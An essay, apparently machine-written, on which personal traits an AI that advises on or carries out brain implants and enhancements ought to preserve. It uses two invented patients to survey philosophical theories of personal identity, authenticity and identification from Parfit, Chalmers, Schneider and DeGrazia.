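# Which Features of a Person an AI Must Preserve When It Offers Transformative Interventions

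## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

A transformative intervention is a treatment or enhancement that can change a person's core traits, values or outlook, and not only their symptoms or abilities. Deep brain stimulation (DBS), in which surgeons implant electrodes that deliver an adjustable current to a chosen area of the brain, may already be one. DBS has therapeutic benefits, but ethicists have argued for years over what else it does to the patient. *Dimensions of the Threat to the Self Posed by Deep Brain Stimulation* reviews that debate and identifies three things the treatment may endanger: personal identity, authenticity (roughly, being true to oneself) and autonomy.

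An AI that recommends or carries out transformative interventions needs a rule about what to leave alone. Protecting every trait would forbid much of the benefit, because the benefit often comes from changing traits. But if the rule protected nothing, the AI could in effect replace a person with a happier one. So the question is which features of a person the AI must preserve, and how much of the person's welfare it may give up to preserve them.

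### Two cases

Case A concerns an invented patient, Ruth, a 52-year-old librarian who has had severe depression for eleven years. Drugs, psychotherapy and electroconvulsive therapy have all failed. An AI system with access to her records proposes a brain implant. It predicts that the implant will probably lift her mood and will probably change her personality. Ruth is dry, guarded and careful, and she has a few close friends. With the implant, she would likely become more outgoing and impulsive, and less patient with the quiet work she has built her life around.

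Case B concerns Daniel, also invented, a healthy thirty-four-year-old who teaches mathematics. An AI offers him a large enhancement that would give him much better memory and reasoning, steadier moods and a wider range of feeling. He would probably outgrow his job and perhaps some of his friendships, and he might come to care about things he now finds empty. If he refuses, he continues a life he likes, whereas Ruth would remain ill if she refused.

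People usually call the first case a treatment and the second an enhancement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) defines an enhancement as a biomedical intervention that improves human form or functioning beyond what health requires. It adds that no technology is an enhancement in itself. The same ankle surgery is a treatment for an injured cyclist and an enhancement for a healthy one who wants a competitive advantage.

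That division doesn't tell us which interventions are transformative. Corticosteroids for an allergy are a treatment and leave the character alone, while Ruth's implant is a treatment and might not. Nor is the edge of "transformative" sharp. After eleven years of depression it is hard to say whether Ruth's caution is a symptom or a trait, and an AI that files it under symptoms will see nothing there to protect. (The philosopher L. A. Paul's "transformative experience" is a narrower idea: an experience that teaches what the person could not know beforehand and also changes what they value. Ruth remembers being well, so her case may fit it less neatly than Daniel's.)

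### Why "it makes them better off" may not settle it

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of it into three families, which can have different implications for Ruth. Hedonists count the balance of pleasure over pain, so a lifted mood is a gain almost by definition. On a desire theory, a life goes well when the person gets what they want, but the implant may change what Ruth wants, leaving it unclear whether her old or new desires should count. An objective-list theory counts certain goods, such as friendship or accomplishment, whether or not the person wants them. On that view, the implant could make Ruth's life better by giving her more company and worse by taking away from the work she did well.

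The choice of theory matters a good deal if an AI is going to score welfare. The same encyclopedia entry describes a soul waiting to be born who must choose between eighty years of rich human life and the faintly pleasant life of an oyster, which can last as long as the soul likes. If welfare is just the quantity of pleasure, a long enough oyster life is better than the human one. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived, though some accept the oyster. An AI that scored welfare by quantity of pleasure would offer people lives like the oyster's whenever those lives scored higher.

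Suppose everyone agreed on a theory. Three doubts would remain.

Welfare is good *for* someone, so a gain counts as Ruth's only if she still exists to receive it. People also care about things other than their own welfare. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit vast estates and means to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, and he asks his wife to treat any later husband who has lost them as somebody else. Telling him that the later man will be comfortable would not address this fear. A benefit can also be real without the AI having the right to impose it.

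A welfarist, who holds that well-being is the only value, can reply that ideals and consent matter only insofar as they make lives go better or worse. If that is right, knowing whether people would be better off is enough to decide whether to make the offer, as long as we count everyone's welfare and the harm of ignoring people's wishes. Much of the disagreement about cases A and B is about whether to accept this reply.

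A more practical worry is that enhancements involve trade-offs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on enhancement, this is because biomedical enhancements act on particular capacities and never on whole persons. Faster reflexes might help a fighter pilot but make an airline pilot more error-prone. Daniel's "large enhancement" would be a bundle of such changes, each with its own drawbacks, and whether he is "better off" would depend on their combined effect.

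### What the AI might be doing

An AI could play four quite different parts in these cases, and only one of them is commonplace in 2026.

The most common role is adviser. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a language model on five consecutive days, in conversations of 15 to 20 minutes. The model had either no personal information, summaries of the participant's earlier sessions, or a profile drawn from an intake survey. Participants' perceptions of the AI's competence, usefulness and closeness depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. These were paid volunteers talking about relationships, so the results may not apply to decisions about brain implants. But the paper also cites a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after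 20-minute conversations. An adviser leaves the decision with Ruth, but still has a lot of influence over it through what it mentions and how it describes the person she would become.

A designer decides which part of the brain to stimulate or which molecule to make, and so which traits the change will affect. Software already helps chemists search for drugs, but an AI that designs a change of character, trading one trait against another, is best treated as a future possibility. It would make its choices before anyone consented, because Daniel can only accept or refuse the intervention as a whole.

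An operator runs the device after the surgery. This role already exists in a narrow form. *Dimensions of the Threat to the Self Posed by Deep Brain Stimulation* cites studies of "closed-loop" implants, which record brain activity and adjust the stimulation in response. Little and colleagues published on this kind of adaptive stimulation in advanced Parkinson's disease in 2013. Such a controller tracks a signal in the brain but does not represent the patient's character. An AI that took Ruth's personality into account when adjusting her current would be different, and it too is best treated as a future possibility.

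In the fourth role, stand-in, the AI estimates what a patient who cannot decide would have chosen. This role is still at the research stage. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents a first proof of concept, built on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, criticises a more ambitious proposal, the "personalised patient preference predictor", which would use data about the individual patient instead of demographic patterns. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*, an undated summary of a news story, reports that no hospital had yet deployed an AI surrogate, and that the researcher Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad was preparing a pilot at a US medical facility. The summary is thin evidence for a claim about every hospital, but the claim fits the state of the research.

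One system could hold several of these roles at once, which raises a problem that none of them has alone. If the AI operating Ruth's implant also advised her on whether to keep the current settings, it would be asking for her approval while she was in a mood that it had set.

### The terms

**Numerical identity** is being one and the same individual at two times, however much that individual has changed. A diary is still the one you bought after its pages yellow, but it no longer exists once it has burned to ash. **Narrative identity** is a person's sense of who they are, formed by the traits, relationships and life story they recognise as their own. An adolescent who asks "Who am I?" in an identity crisis is unsure of their narrative identity. *Personal Identity Theory*, a chapter on bioethics, points out that such a person has not usually lost their memory.

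Everyday speech blurs the two. If Ruth's sister says after the operation that Ruth is "a different person", she means that Ruth has become a different *sort* of person. She isn't denying numerical identity, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* explains, saying that someone has become a different person presupposes that she existed before and exists now. The encyclopedia also notes that a self-conception can be false, as with someone who is convinced that he is Napoleon. So Ruth might sincerely go on describing herself as cautious while everyone around her watches her take risks.

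Neither term measures how much of the old Ruth remains. Two more ideas, which Parfit defined in that 1973 paper, do this better. **Psychological connectedness**, which comes in degrees, consists of direct links between a person at two times: a memory and the experience remembered, an intention and the later act, a character trait present at both times. **Psychological continuity** is a chain of such links. I may remember nothing of some day long ago, but if on each day since I remembered the day before, there is continuity of memory between that day and now.

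The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) defines continuity more fully as overlapping chains of *strong* connectedness, meaning a significant number of direct links at each step. It illustrates the need for chains with an example from Thomas Reid. A retired general remembers capturing an enemy standard as a young officer, and as an officer he remembered stealing apples as a boy. The general has forgotten the theft, but a chain of memories still links him to the boy. Connectedness is not transitive (A can connect to B and B to C without A connecting to C), but continuity is, because it is made of chains.

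Some made-up numbers show what this means for case A. Suppose we could count the links between Ruth at thirty and Ruth a year later, and that ordinary life preserves 90 per cent of them each year. After twenty years, about 12 per cent remain (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Ruth is then only weakly connected to her thirty-year-old self, but continuity holds because every yearly step was strong. Now suppose an implant brought Ruth down to 12 per cent in a single month. She would be as connected to the earlier Ruth as in the slow case, but her continuity would be in doubt, because it would depend on how many links a step needs to count as "strong". The speed of a change can therefore affect continuity even when connectedness is the same. The calculation is crude because it treats every link as equal, and few people would value the memory of a bus route as much as their love for their children.

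The last term is **identification**, a person's considered endorsement of a trait, desire or change as their own. Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of the underlying structure in 1971, and course notes from Pomona College collect his definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. A second-order volition is a second-order desire that a particular first-order desire be the person's will, the one that actually moves them to act. While depressed, Ruth wants to stay in bed, but she wishes her weaker desire to see her friends would move her to act instead. If the implant brings this about, she acts on a motive she had already endorsed. The implant may also give her a taste for gambling, which she had not endorsed.

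Identifying with a trait is different from benefiting from it. Ruth could be better off on all three theories and still regard her new boldness as something the device does to her, or she could embrace a trait that makes her life go worse. Identification can also change over time. Ruth may endorse different things before and after the operation, and the implant may have helped to produce the later endorsement. Some interventions put at risk the capacity to endorse anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on enhancement describes a hypothetical "pro-social" enhancement that leaves people conformist, unreflective and easy to manipulate. Such people might report that they were content with the change, but their reports would be very weak evidence that they endorsed it.

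### Three questions

These terms let us separate three questions that people often ask together. The first is whether the person survives the change, which concerns numerical identity. The second is whether they remain recognisably themselves, which concerns narrative identity and usually connectedness as well. The third is whether they authorised the change, which concerns permission and depends on what they understood and agreed to, or on who had the standing to agree for them.

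Professional philosophers also confuse the first two. *Personal Identity Theory* criticizes the bioethicist Walter Glannon for suggesting that gene therapy on someone's mental traits could alter their identity "through time". According to the chapter, he rightly saw how far such therapy could change a person's self-conception but wrongly inferred that a numerically different person might result, a mistake he avoided in later work. An AI could make the same mistake in two ways. It might refuse Ruth the implant because it thinks the implant would "kill" her, when the real worry is a change of character. Or it might establish that she would survive and conclude that nothing about her identity was at stake.

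Variations on case A show that whether Ruth survives, whether she is recognisably herself and whether she authorised the change can have different answers. If she agrees to the implant and dies in surgery, she authorised the procedure but did not survive it. If a technician instead switches the device to a new setting without asking her, and the Ruth her friends knew before the illness comes back, she has survived and is recognisably herself but did not authorise the change. If she understands the prediction, wants the bolder character and gets it, but her sister sees nothing of the old Ruth in her, then she authorised the change that makes her hard to recognise.

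The second question must also specify to whom the person should be recognisable. *Personal Identity Theory* discusses Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer's distinction between interventions that act on the brain directly, such as DBS, and those that work through the person's own thinking, such as psychotherapy. A patient takes an active part in the changes that therapy brings but is more passive in DBS, so the change may come abruptly, with little connection to her life story, and she may not notice it. Ruth could then still be herself by her own test but not by her sister's, and an AI that relied only on Ruth's reports would miss the change.

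Authorisation is easy to confuse with identification. Ruth authorises the implant beforehand, but she may or may not identify with its results. A patient can disown a change she consented to, or be grateful for one that nobody asked her about. The third question, whether Ruth authorises the change, also depends partly on the first, whether she survives it. If she would not survive, she is consenting to her own replacement, and the person who wakes up with the new character has not consented to anything.

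## Does the same person survive the change?

Before an AI scores anyone's welfare, it should ask whether the person will survive the intervention, because a gain in welfare belongs to them only if they still exist to receive it.

Ruth passes this test fairly easily. Her surgeons would add electrodes to her brain but otherwise leave it as it is, and she would wake up with her memories and most of her plans. Daniel's case is harder, partly because it doesn't specify how the AI would enhance him. Drugs or gene therapy could change the brain he already has. One day surgeons might instead gradually replace his brain tissue with electronic parts, and the main theories of personal identity disagree about whether he would survive that.

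### What the theories require

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who have written on personal identity since the early twentieth century favour some psychological view. These views go back to John Locke, who defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as the same thing at different times and places. Locke held that a person's identity reaches as far back as their consciousness does (Coseru 2024, *Artificial Minds and the Dilemma of Personal Identity*).

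If "consciousness" here means only memory, the theory fails. Reid's example of the forgetful general showed that memory must work through chains. Joseph Butler objected that the theory is also circular. People can remember only their own experiences, so we must know who had an experience before we can call anything a memory of it. Parfit answers with "quasi-memory", an apparent memory that a real past experience caused in the right way, whoever had that experience. In his example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane, who has never been to Venice, then quasi-remembers Paul's experience of seeing lightning strike a bell tower there, even though she is not Paul.

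Sleep is another problem for theories that base identity on memory alone. Nobody remembers last night's dreamless hours, so these theories imply that the person asleep in your bed was someone else. The usual fix is to count every mental state that an earlier one helped to cause as a link between the earlier and later person, including beliefs that lasted through the night.

On Parfit's version, a future person is Daniel if that person is psychologically continuous with him and nobody else is. An intervention must therefore preserve strong connectedness at each step. Parfit counts connectedness as strong when the number of direct links over a day is at least half the number in most actual lives. This threshold is arbitrary, but applying it to the earlier example, in which Ruth kept 12 per cent of her links after a month, shows that her survival could depend on how fast the technicians turned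 up the current. Continuity would hold if she lost the links at an even rate, because about 93 per cent would survive each day (0.932³⁰ ≈ 0.12), but it would fail if the whole loss happened overnight.

Most biological views instead hold that you survive as long as your organism stays alive, with or without a mind. Olson (2003), in *An Argument for Animalism*, defends the claim that each of us is a human organism, and David DeGrazia has brought a similar view into bioethics. This fits the ordinary belief that you were once a foetus, although no adult is psychologically continuous with a twelve-week foetus. It also avoids the problem of a second thinker. The animal in your chair has a working brain and seems to think, so if you are not that animal, there are two thinkers in your chair.

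If surgeons moved your brain into another body, most people would say that you went with it, but the organism seems to stay behind with an empty head. Madden (2024), in *Personal Identity and the Self*, calls this the classic challenge to animalism. Some animalists respond by questioning whether psychology is irrelevant to an organism's persistence.

Other philosophers tie a person's survival to consciousness or the capacity for it. Jeff McMahan requires the same brain, working well enough to support consciousness. Barry Dainton and Tim Bayne require continuity in the stream of consciousness, or in whatever gives us the capacity for it. Memory and character aren't essential on either view, so Daniel could survive an operation that erased everything he knows and values. The biological view has the same consequence.

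Butler, and more recently Richard Swinburne, thought that identity consists in none of these continuities. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, uses "the intuitive view" for the claim that identity is all or nothing and is a further fact beyond such continuities. This view seems to require something like an indivisible soul. If so, an intervention must leave that soul in place to preserve the person, and nobody knows how to check whether it has.

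### Parfit's division and his spectrum

Parfit uses two imaginary cases to argue that identity is less important than it looks.

The division case starts with a whole-brain transplant. Surgeons move your brain into your identical sibling's healthy body, and the person who wakes up has your memories and character. That person is surely you. People also survive with only one working hemisphere, for instance after a stroke. So you should survive if surgeons transplant one hemisphere and destroy the other. Now suppose they transplant both hemispheres, each into a different sibling's body. Parfit has to assume that the two halves are equally capable and that surgeons could divide the lower brain, which may never be possible. Two people wake up, and each seems to remember your life.

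If each half of your brain is transplanted into a different body and both transplants succeed, there are two resulting people. You can't be both of them, because you are one person. It is hard to see how you could be just one of them, since there is no reason to favour either. But if you are neither, the success of the second transplant has ended your existence, when one transplant alone would have preserved it.

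Parfit accepts that you are neither of the two resulting people, but denies that this is nearly as bad as death. He writes R for psychological connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause, and U for uniqueness, the fact that R holds between you and only one future person. Personal identity is then R plus U. The existence of a second future person doesn't change your relation to the first, so U can't add much value. R must therefore be what fundamentally matters, and Parfit counts any cause as the right kind.

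Parfit uses a long series of possible operations to challenge the belief that "Will it be me?" always has a yes-or-no answer. In the first, the surgeons do nothing. In the second, they replace a few of your cells with different ones, and you wake up with one or two of Greta Garbo's apparent memories and a new liking for acting. Each later operation replaces more cells and brings more of Garbo's traits. In the last, the surgeons destroy your brain and body and build an exact replica of Garbo at thirty.

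You clearly survive the operations at the near end, but not the last one. So either there is a sharp line, where a few cells and one small trait make the difference between life and death, or there is no right answer about whether you survive some of the operations in the middle. Parfit finds the sharp line incredible, especially since no experiment could locate it. He concludes that "Will it be me?" is an empty question for those middle operations. If you knew which cells and traits would change, you would already know everything about what was going to happen. Any line we drew by convention would be arbitrary, so it couldn't make one operation as good as survival and the next as bad as death.

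The main reply to Parfit is that he reasons in the wrong direction. We already know that survival matters, so if it turns out to consist in non-branching continuity, we should start valuing non-branching continuity. Ernest Sosa compares this to someone who loves cubes and has no reason to stop after learning that a cube is a six-sided solid with square faces. Weir responds with the example of someone who values amethyst because they think it magically prevents drunkenness, then learns that it is ordinary violet quartz. That person could quite reasonably change their mind about its value. Which comparison fits depends on whether we valued survival because we thought it was something deeper than continuity, and many people probably did.

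Mark Johnston offers a more modest version of the reply. He grants that you should care about both people after a division, but he thinks this only extends self-concern sensibly to a bizarre case and shows nothing about ordinary life. This is a good defence for Daniel as long as nobody plans to copy him or rebuild his brain, but it gets weaker as the AI's offers come to resemble such cases.

David Lewis tried to show that identity and continuity always go together by saying that two people shared your body all along and the operation merely separates them. Parfit objected in 1976 that identity and continuity can still differ. For example, if one of the two people dies soon after the division, that person has not survived but still has a continuer, the other one. According to Weir, Lewis conceded that on his theory you can rationally want only that someone will be continuous with you, not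 that this person will be you.

### Daniel's enhancement, in flesh and in silicon

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes replacing one per cent of a man's brain each month for a hundred months with silicon circuits that do the same work. It is hard to believe that any single month's replacement kills him. If losing so little could be fatal, the ordinary death of neurons might be killing all of us unnoticed. But if he survives every step, he survives the whole series, because identity is transitive. Chalmers is "reasonably confident" that this is a form of survival and thinks gradual replacement is the safest method. He extends the argument to enhancement, holding that it is reasonable to think a person survives if engineers overhaul their mind one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage.

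Weir objects that he could probably survive having one per cent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but it doesn't follow that he could survive with a brain made of Lego. Silicon circuits would perform the functions of neurons and Lego wouldn't, but that difference answers the objection only if preserving the function preserves the person, which is what Chalmers needed to prove. Chalmers also suggests that friends and family would come to accept the result as the same man. Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider pointed out that friends and family would accept an undetectable replica too.

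Applied to Daniel, the theories give these verdicts:

| Theory | Drugs or genes greatly change his living brain | Silicon replaces his whole brain over 100 months |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | He survives if each step keeps enough links; a huge overnight change may end him | He survives if the circuits carry on his psychology |
| Same organism | He survives | Disputed |
| Same brain | He survives | He dies, at no clear moment |
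| Capacity for consciousness | He survives | It depends on whether silicon can support consciousness |
| Soul or further fact | Probably survives, but no test can confirm it | Nobody can tell |

Animalists disagree about the silicon case. An artificial heart doesn't end an organism's life, and an artificial brain might not either if the rest of the body stayed alive. In *Animalism with Psychology*, Francescotti develops an account on which we are animals but can survive having many of our organic parts gradually replaced by inorganic ones. Daniel's survival is much harder to defend on a biological view if he is uploaded to a computer and his body is discarded.

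The table also shows how much the method matters. If the AI works on Daniel's living brain, even a very large enhancement seriously threatens his survival only on the psychological view, and only if it happens fast. If the AI replaces the brain, whether he survives depends on which theory is true.

Philosophers don't agree on which theory is right. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view, 17 per cent a biological view and 12 per cent a further-fact view. Asked about a machine that destroys your body and builds a duplicate from new matter, 38 per cent leaned towards calling it survival and 31 per cent towards calling it death. The survey is old, and a vote wouldn't prove any theory true, but this disagreement makes it hard to justify an AI's being certain of one.

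### Schneider's warning

Schneider draws a practical lesson from this disagreement. In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*, she warns that people who enhance themselves "may, unbeknownst to them, end their life in the process".

Schneider's main example comes from a novel by Robert Sawyer. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to scan his mind into an android. After the scan he is still in the machine and still dying, while the android takes over his legal identity. On the theory that a person is a pattern of information, both of them are Jake. Schneider replies that only one can be, and that it must be the man in the machine, because his path through space and time was unbroken. If survival requires an unbroken path, a person cannot survive by uploading.

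This is a strong objection to copying, but a much weaker one to changing a brain that stays in one skull, because the path is never broken. The danger there comes from "too many changes", and Schneider doesn't say how many that is.

Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, recommend "metaphysical humility". They advise people to treat claims about surviving a radical enhancement with suspicion, and to prefer biological enhancements to ones that replace the brain's material. They also want regulators to require sellers to disclose the dispute about identity, as drug makers disclose medical risks, and they suggest counselling like that which many US medical centres require before genetic tests. (Someone who thinks that there is no self to begin with can skip all this and decide on other grounds.)

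They separate survival from consciousness. Schneider thinks we could test for consciousness by putting chips in the relevant brain areas and watching for patients who report that some experience has gone. No similar test would work for survival, because a replica would sincerely insist that it was the original. Even the consciousness test has a gap, as Chalmers notes, because a circuit that copied the neurons' behaviour perfectly would leave the patient's reports unchanged whether or not the experience remained.

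Coseru thinks part of the puzzle comes from assuming that identity and change are incompatible. If organisms are processes rather than things, constant change is part of being alive. This view is more reassuring about changes made by drugs or gene editing than about a move to silicon, because Coseru doubts that manufactured systems could generate and regulate themselves as organisms do.

### A dilemma for transhumanists

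Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death, and some hope to do so by replacing the entire nervous system. These transhumanists tell people that the new life will be wonderful for them, and that they will live to enjoy it because a person is only a pattern that the technology can preserve. Weir argues that these two claims rest on opposite theories.

If the pattern theory is right, survival is easy to secure, but if Parfit is also right, it matters less than people thought. Daniel could still want someone in the future to remember his life and carry out his plans, but he would have no further reason to care whether that person was him. If identity is instead a deep further fact, survival matters as much as people thought, but there is no way to tell which operations preserve it.

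Some transhumanists expect a superintelligent AI to work out whether a person survives such a change. Weir replies that if the facts about identity are logically independent of every physical and psychological fact, no amount of computing power will reveal them. An AI could then predict Daniel's future memories, character and moods without error, yet be unable to determine whether he would still exist. Any confident answer it gave would only reflect a theory of identity that someone had built into it.

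Weir concludes that we should favour conservative enhancements either way. If continuity matters, we should keep as much of it as we can, and if souls matter, we should disturb as little as possible. The conclusion about continuity doesn't follow, because people can value something and still give up some of it for other goods, as emigrants do when they leave a familiar life behind. If Daniel should care about continuity, he has a reason to want less change, but other reasons could outweigh it.

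### Does a child survive growing up?

*Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) argues against criteria for personal identity that are too strict. An infant who becomes an adult gains enormous mental powers, develops a different emotional life and loses some abilities, such as learning a new language without an accent. If the child survives these changes, in whatever sense of identity we think is important, then an adult should also survive a change that is no more profound. A criterion strict enough to rule out surviving radical enhancement may imply that the child doesn't survive into adulthood either, yet we don't think that growing up is a misfortune.

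Bostrom makes the same point against Walter Glannon, who argued that a life of 200 years would be undesirable because memories and intentions couldn't connect its beginning and end. By that standard, small children shouldn't want to grow up, because adults don't remember being very young and toddlers don't plan for their thirties.

This argument works against some strict criteria but not others. Daniel at four and Daniel at thirty-four are the same organism with the same brain, however much he has learned. Someone who requires the same brain can therefore consistently forbid replacing it with silicon and still allow children to grow up.

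The comparison with a child growing up seriously weakens a criterion that counts how many traits and memories last. A defender can appeal to continuity instead of connectedness. A child changes over thousands of days, each strongly linked to the next, and the changes come largely from what the child does and learns. An overnight enhancement would have neither feature. That is a good answer, but anyone who gives it should accept that a person would survive an enhancement that was just as slow and worked in the same way. Bostrom lists gradual change among seven conditions under which the case for preserved identity is strongest.

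The defender might also say that a four-year-old has few settled commitments to lose, while Daniel has a profession, friends and convictions. This may be a good objection to the enhancement, but it concerns what sort of person Daniel would be, so it isn't a reason to think he would be dead. Bostrom reports that DeGrazia thinks objections to enhancement based on either kind of identity largely fail, although DeGrazia mostly discusses moderate enhancements.

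### Acting while the theories disagree

An AI could require an offer to pass four tests: the organism stays alive, most of the original brain keeps working, the capacity for consciousness is never lost, and each day's change leaves most of the psychological links in place. A slow enhancement of Daniel's living brain could pass all four, and so could Ruth's implant if its effects came on gradually.

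The list must include the psychological test, because an operation that wiped Daniel's memory would pass all the others. It also needs the physical tests, because an upload that destroyed his body might pass the psychological one. Deciding by majority vote would be a mistake, because an intervention usually passes or fails the organism and brain tests together, so counting both gives one family of theories two votes.

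An AI's warnings should be proportionate to the doubt about whether the person would survive the change. It should tell Daniel that many philosophers would regard the silicon version as his death, but telling Ruth the same about her electrodes would frighten her for very little reason.

The harm this caution does depends on what the person would otherwise lose. Suppose the silicon version would make each of Daniel's remaining years 50% better, and he has a probability *q* of surviving the change. Refusing gives him 1 per year and accepting gives him an average of 1.5*q*, so he gains on average only if *q* is above two thirds. Philosophers are so divided that a *q* this high would be hard to defend. (Treating their disagreement as a chance of dying is disputable, but it is difficult to be cautious without doing something similar.) For Jake Sullivan, who could die at any moment, a much smaller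 *q* would justify accepting. A rule that required a change to pass every test would rule out an operation that replaced his failing brain piece by piece, and he would then die according to every theory except perhaps the one that says people have souls.

An artificial hippocampus is a less exotic case that may come sooner. Turner and Schneider mention a laboratory at the University of Southern California that is developing one for people with severe memory loss. The device would replace brain tissue, so a strict same-brain test would count against it, and more heavily the more of the brain it replaced. On the psychological view, the device might keep the patient in existence. An AI that vetoed it on same-brain grounds would protect the tissue but let the memories go. Such a veto makes sense for Daniel, who has a good life to lose, but much less sense for someone whose mind is already failing.

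## Traits proposed as ones that must not be altered

Even if Ruth and Daniel would both survive, the AI must still decide which of their features to leave alone. The simplest rule would be a list of traits that it may never change. It is hard to find a trait that belongs on such a list, though the list itself would be easy to write down and check.

### The worry about becoming someone else

*Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics about using biotechnology for purposes other than healing, makes a well-known case for caution. The Council argues that people want happiness for themselves, so they wouldn't want it if they had to become someone else to get it. The Council adds that we hesitate to call a person with Alzheimer's disease happy, however cheerful he seems, because his memory loss has cut him off from the life that made him who he is.

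Selective changes to memory could do subtler damage. If a doctor removed Lady Macbeth's guilt, she would still be a murderer, but no longer the person whose conscience troubled her. The Council sees a similar danger in drugs that lift people's moods whatever happens to them. People form an identity partly by responding to events in their lives, and they stop doing so if they feel content regardless.

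Ruth's implant might have this effect, since the current would lift her mood on bad days as well as good ones. But the Council also expects the new drugs to greatly help people with chronic depression, because they can restore the capacity for fitting emotions. Its objection therefore applies more clearly to Daniel, who already has that capacity.

The bioethicist Carl Elliott describes the worry in terms of authenticity. *True to Oneself?* (Bolt, 2007) discusses Elliott's example of an accountant in Illinois who looks at his lawn mower and his house in the suburbs and wonders whether this is all there is. Prozac might cheer him up. Elliott worries that the improved personality wouldn't be the accountant's own, and thinks the man may be better off seeing his situation clearly than feeling better about it.

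Some patients report the opposite. The psychiatrist Peter Kramer described people who, after stopping Prozac, said they had felt fully like themselves only while taking it. If Ruth said this about her implant, Elliott could reply that the device had produced the feeling, and she could reply that her illness had produced the feeling she had before. Neither could settle the disagreement by appealing to how authentic she felt.

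### DeGrazia's seven candidates

DeGrazia (2005) thinks, in *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, that much of the worry comes from confusing narrative identity with numerical identity, as Glannon did. Critics can avoid the confusion by talking only about narrative identity, but they must then explain what is wrong with changing someone's self-conception with her consent.

DeGrazia accepts, for the sake of argument, that some traits form the core of a person. The core might include basic capacities, such as thinking, planning and caring for others, along with traits that a particular person regards as self-defining, such as being an intellectual or a humanitarian. He denies that this means nobody may change them. He calls a trait "inviolable" if nobody should significantly alter it, even in pursuit of important goals in life, and he considers the seven traits that seem most likely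 to qualify.

He starts with psychological style, meaning how worried or confident, suspicious or trusting a person is. Psychotherapists often try to change this, and there are no grounds for saying an anxious person must stay anxious. We also usually applaud people who try to change their personality if they are excessively shy or relentlessly sarcastic.

DeGrazia allows exceptions to both. A change that cut someone off from reality would be bad even if it was pleasant, and some unglamorous personalities are closely linked to virtues. A modest, sincere person who isn't lively at receptions may be better left alone. Ruth may be like this if her guardedness also makes her a friend who keeps secrets.

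General intelligence, which includes memory, gets the longest discussion. Parents try to raise their children's intelligence, and retired people do crosswords to preserve theirs. A critic could say that these activities only help people reach their genetic potential, while genetic enhancement changes that potential. DeGrazia replies that genes and environment interact constantly to produce intelligence, so there is no reason to single out the genome as its real source. He speaks English both because of his genes and because he grew up among English speakers, and he would have spoken no language if baboons had raised him. The genome also changes through mutation. If a lucky mutation made him cleverer, we would treat the new level of intelligence as his own, and he sees no reason to treat a deliberate change differently.

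The need for sleep is not a trait that must be left unaltered. Some people find that vigorous exercise or meditation slightly reduces it, and people generally don't object.

DeGrazia is less sure about normal aging, because abolishing it would remove something every human life has included. He admits he doesn't know how to determine whether aging is inviolable. Slowing aging is easier to defend. Medicine and public health added about thirty years to American life expectancy in the twentieth century, so a particular limit on lifespan can't be inviolable, even if aging is.

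The Council wrote that every cell marks us as male or female and that it is hard to imagine a characteristic more essential than gender. DeGrazia's counterexample is Christine, who grew up as Chris, came to regard herself as female, had surgery in her thirties and remembers being male. If gender were essential to numerical identity, Christine would be a new person with false memories of someone else's life, which DeGrazia finds extraordinarily implausible. Gender can be central to a person's narrative identity at one time and still change.

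The last candidate is membership of the species *Homo sapiens*. George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed an international treaty against reproductive cloning and inheritable genetic modification, partly because they thought these could alter the essence of humanity. DeGrazia concludes only that there is substantial doubt about whether species membership is inviolable. Earlier hominids may have been human too, so leaving *Homo sapiens* might not mean leaving humanity. A person's species may also depend on who their parents were, in which case no later change to their genes could affect it. He also imagines people with an extra artificial chromosome who can have fertile children only with one another. He thinks they would still be human in any sense that matters morally, though the risk to reproduction might justify limiting the procedure to consenting adults.

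In most of these arguments, DeGrazia finds an accepted way of changing the trait and argues that the technology does nothing different in kind. This defeats a rule against ever changing the trait, but it doesn't establish how much change is acceptable. Crosswords and Daniel's enhancement might both improve his memory, but only the enhancement could make him outgrow his job. An AI could also require a stronger reason to change Ruth's personality than to change how long she sleeps, because DeGrazia argues only against absolute protection for the seven traits.

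He also sets aside extreme personality changes as unrealistic, although he grants that they could leave friends unsure how to relate to the "new" person. Bolt describes a man who already had this problem. He chose DBS for obsessive-compulsive disorder after twenty-two years of drugs and psychotherapy had failed. The doctors took a year to adjust the electrodes. Some settings made him tireless, impulsive and assertive, while others made him intensely happy. His family and friends didn't recognise him as the man they knew, and he lost some friends.

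The seven candidates do not include moral outlook, although DeGrazia comes close when he says that a personality linked to virtue might be better left alone. The omission is a large one because people in surveys tend to rate moral traits as more essential to who someone is than memory or intelligence. Parfit's young socialist was afraid of losing his ideals, and would not have minded losing some sleep or gaining some intelligence.

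Ronald Bailey, who reported on a talk in which DeGrazia discussed the same traits, thinks instead that the narrative of a person's life is the core that must not be altered (*How to Be Inhuman*, Reason). This narrative is the sum of the person's experiences, and he thinks dementia can destroy it but enhancement doesn't. An AI that adopted this view would protect Daniel's memories, but it could make him cruel as long as he remembered having been kind.

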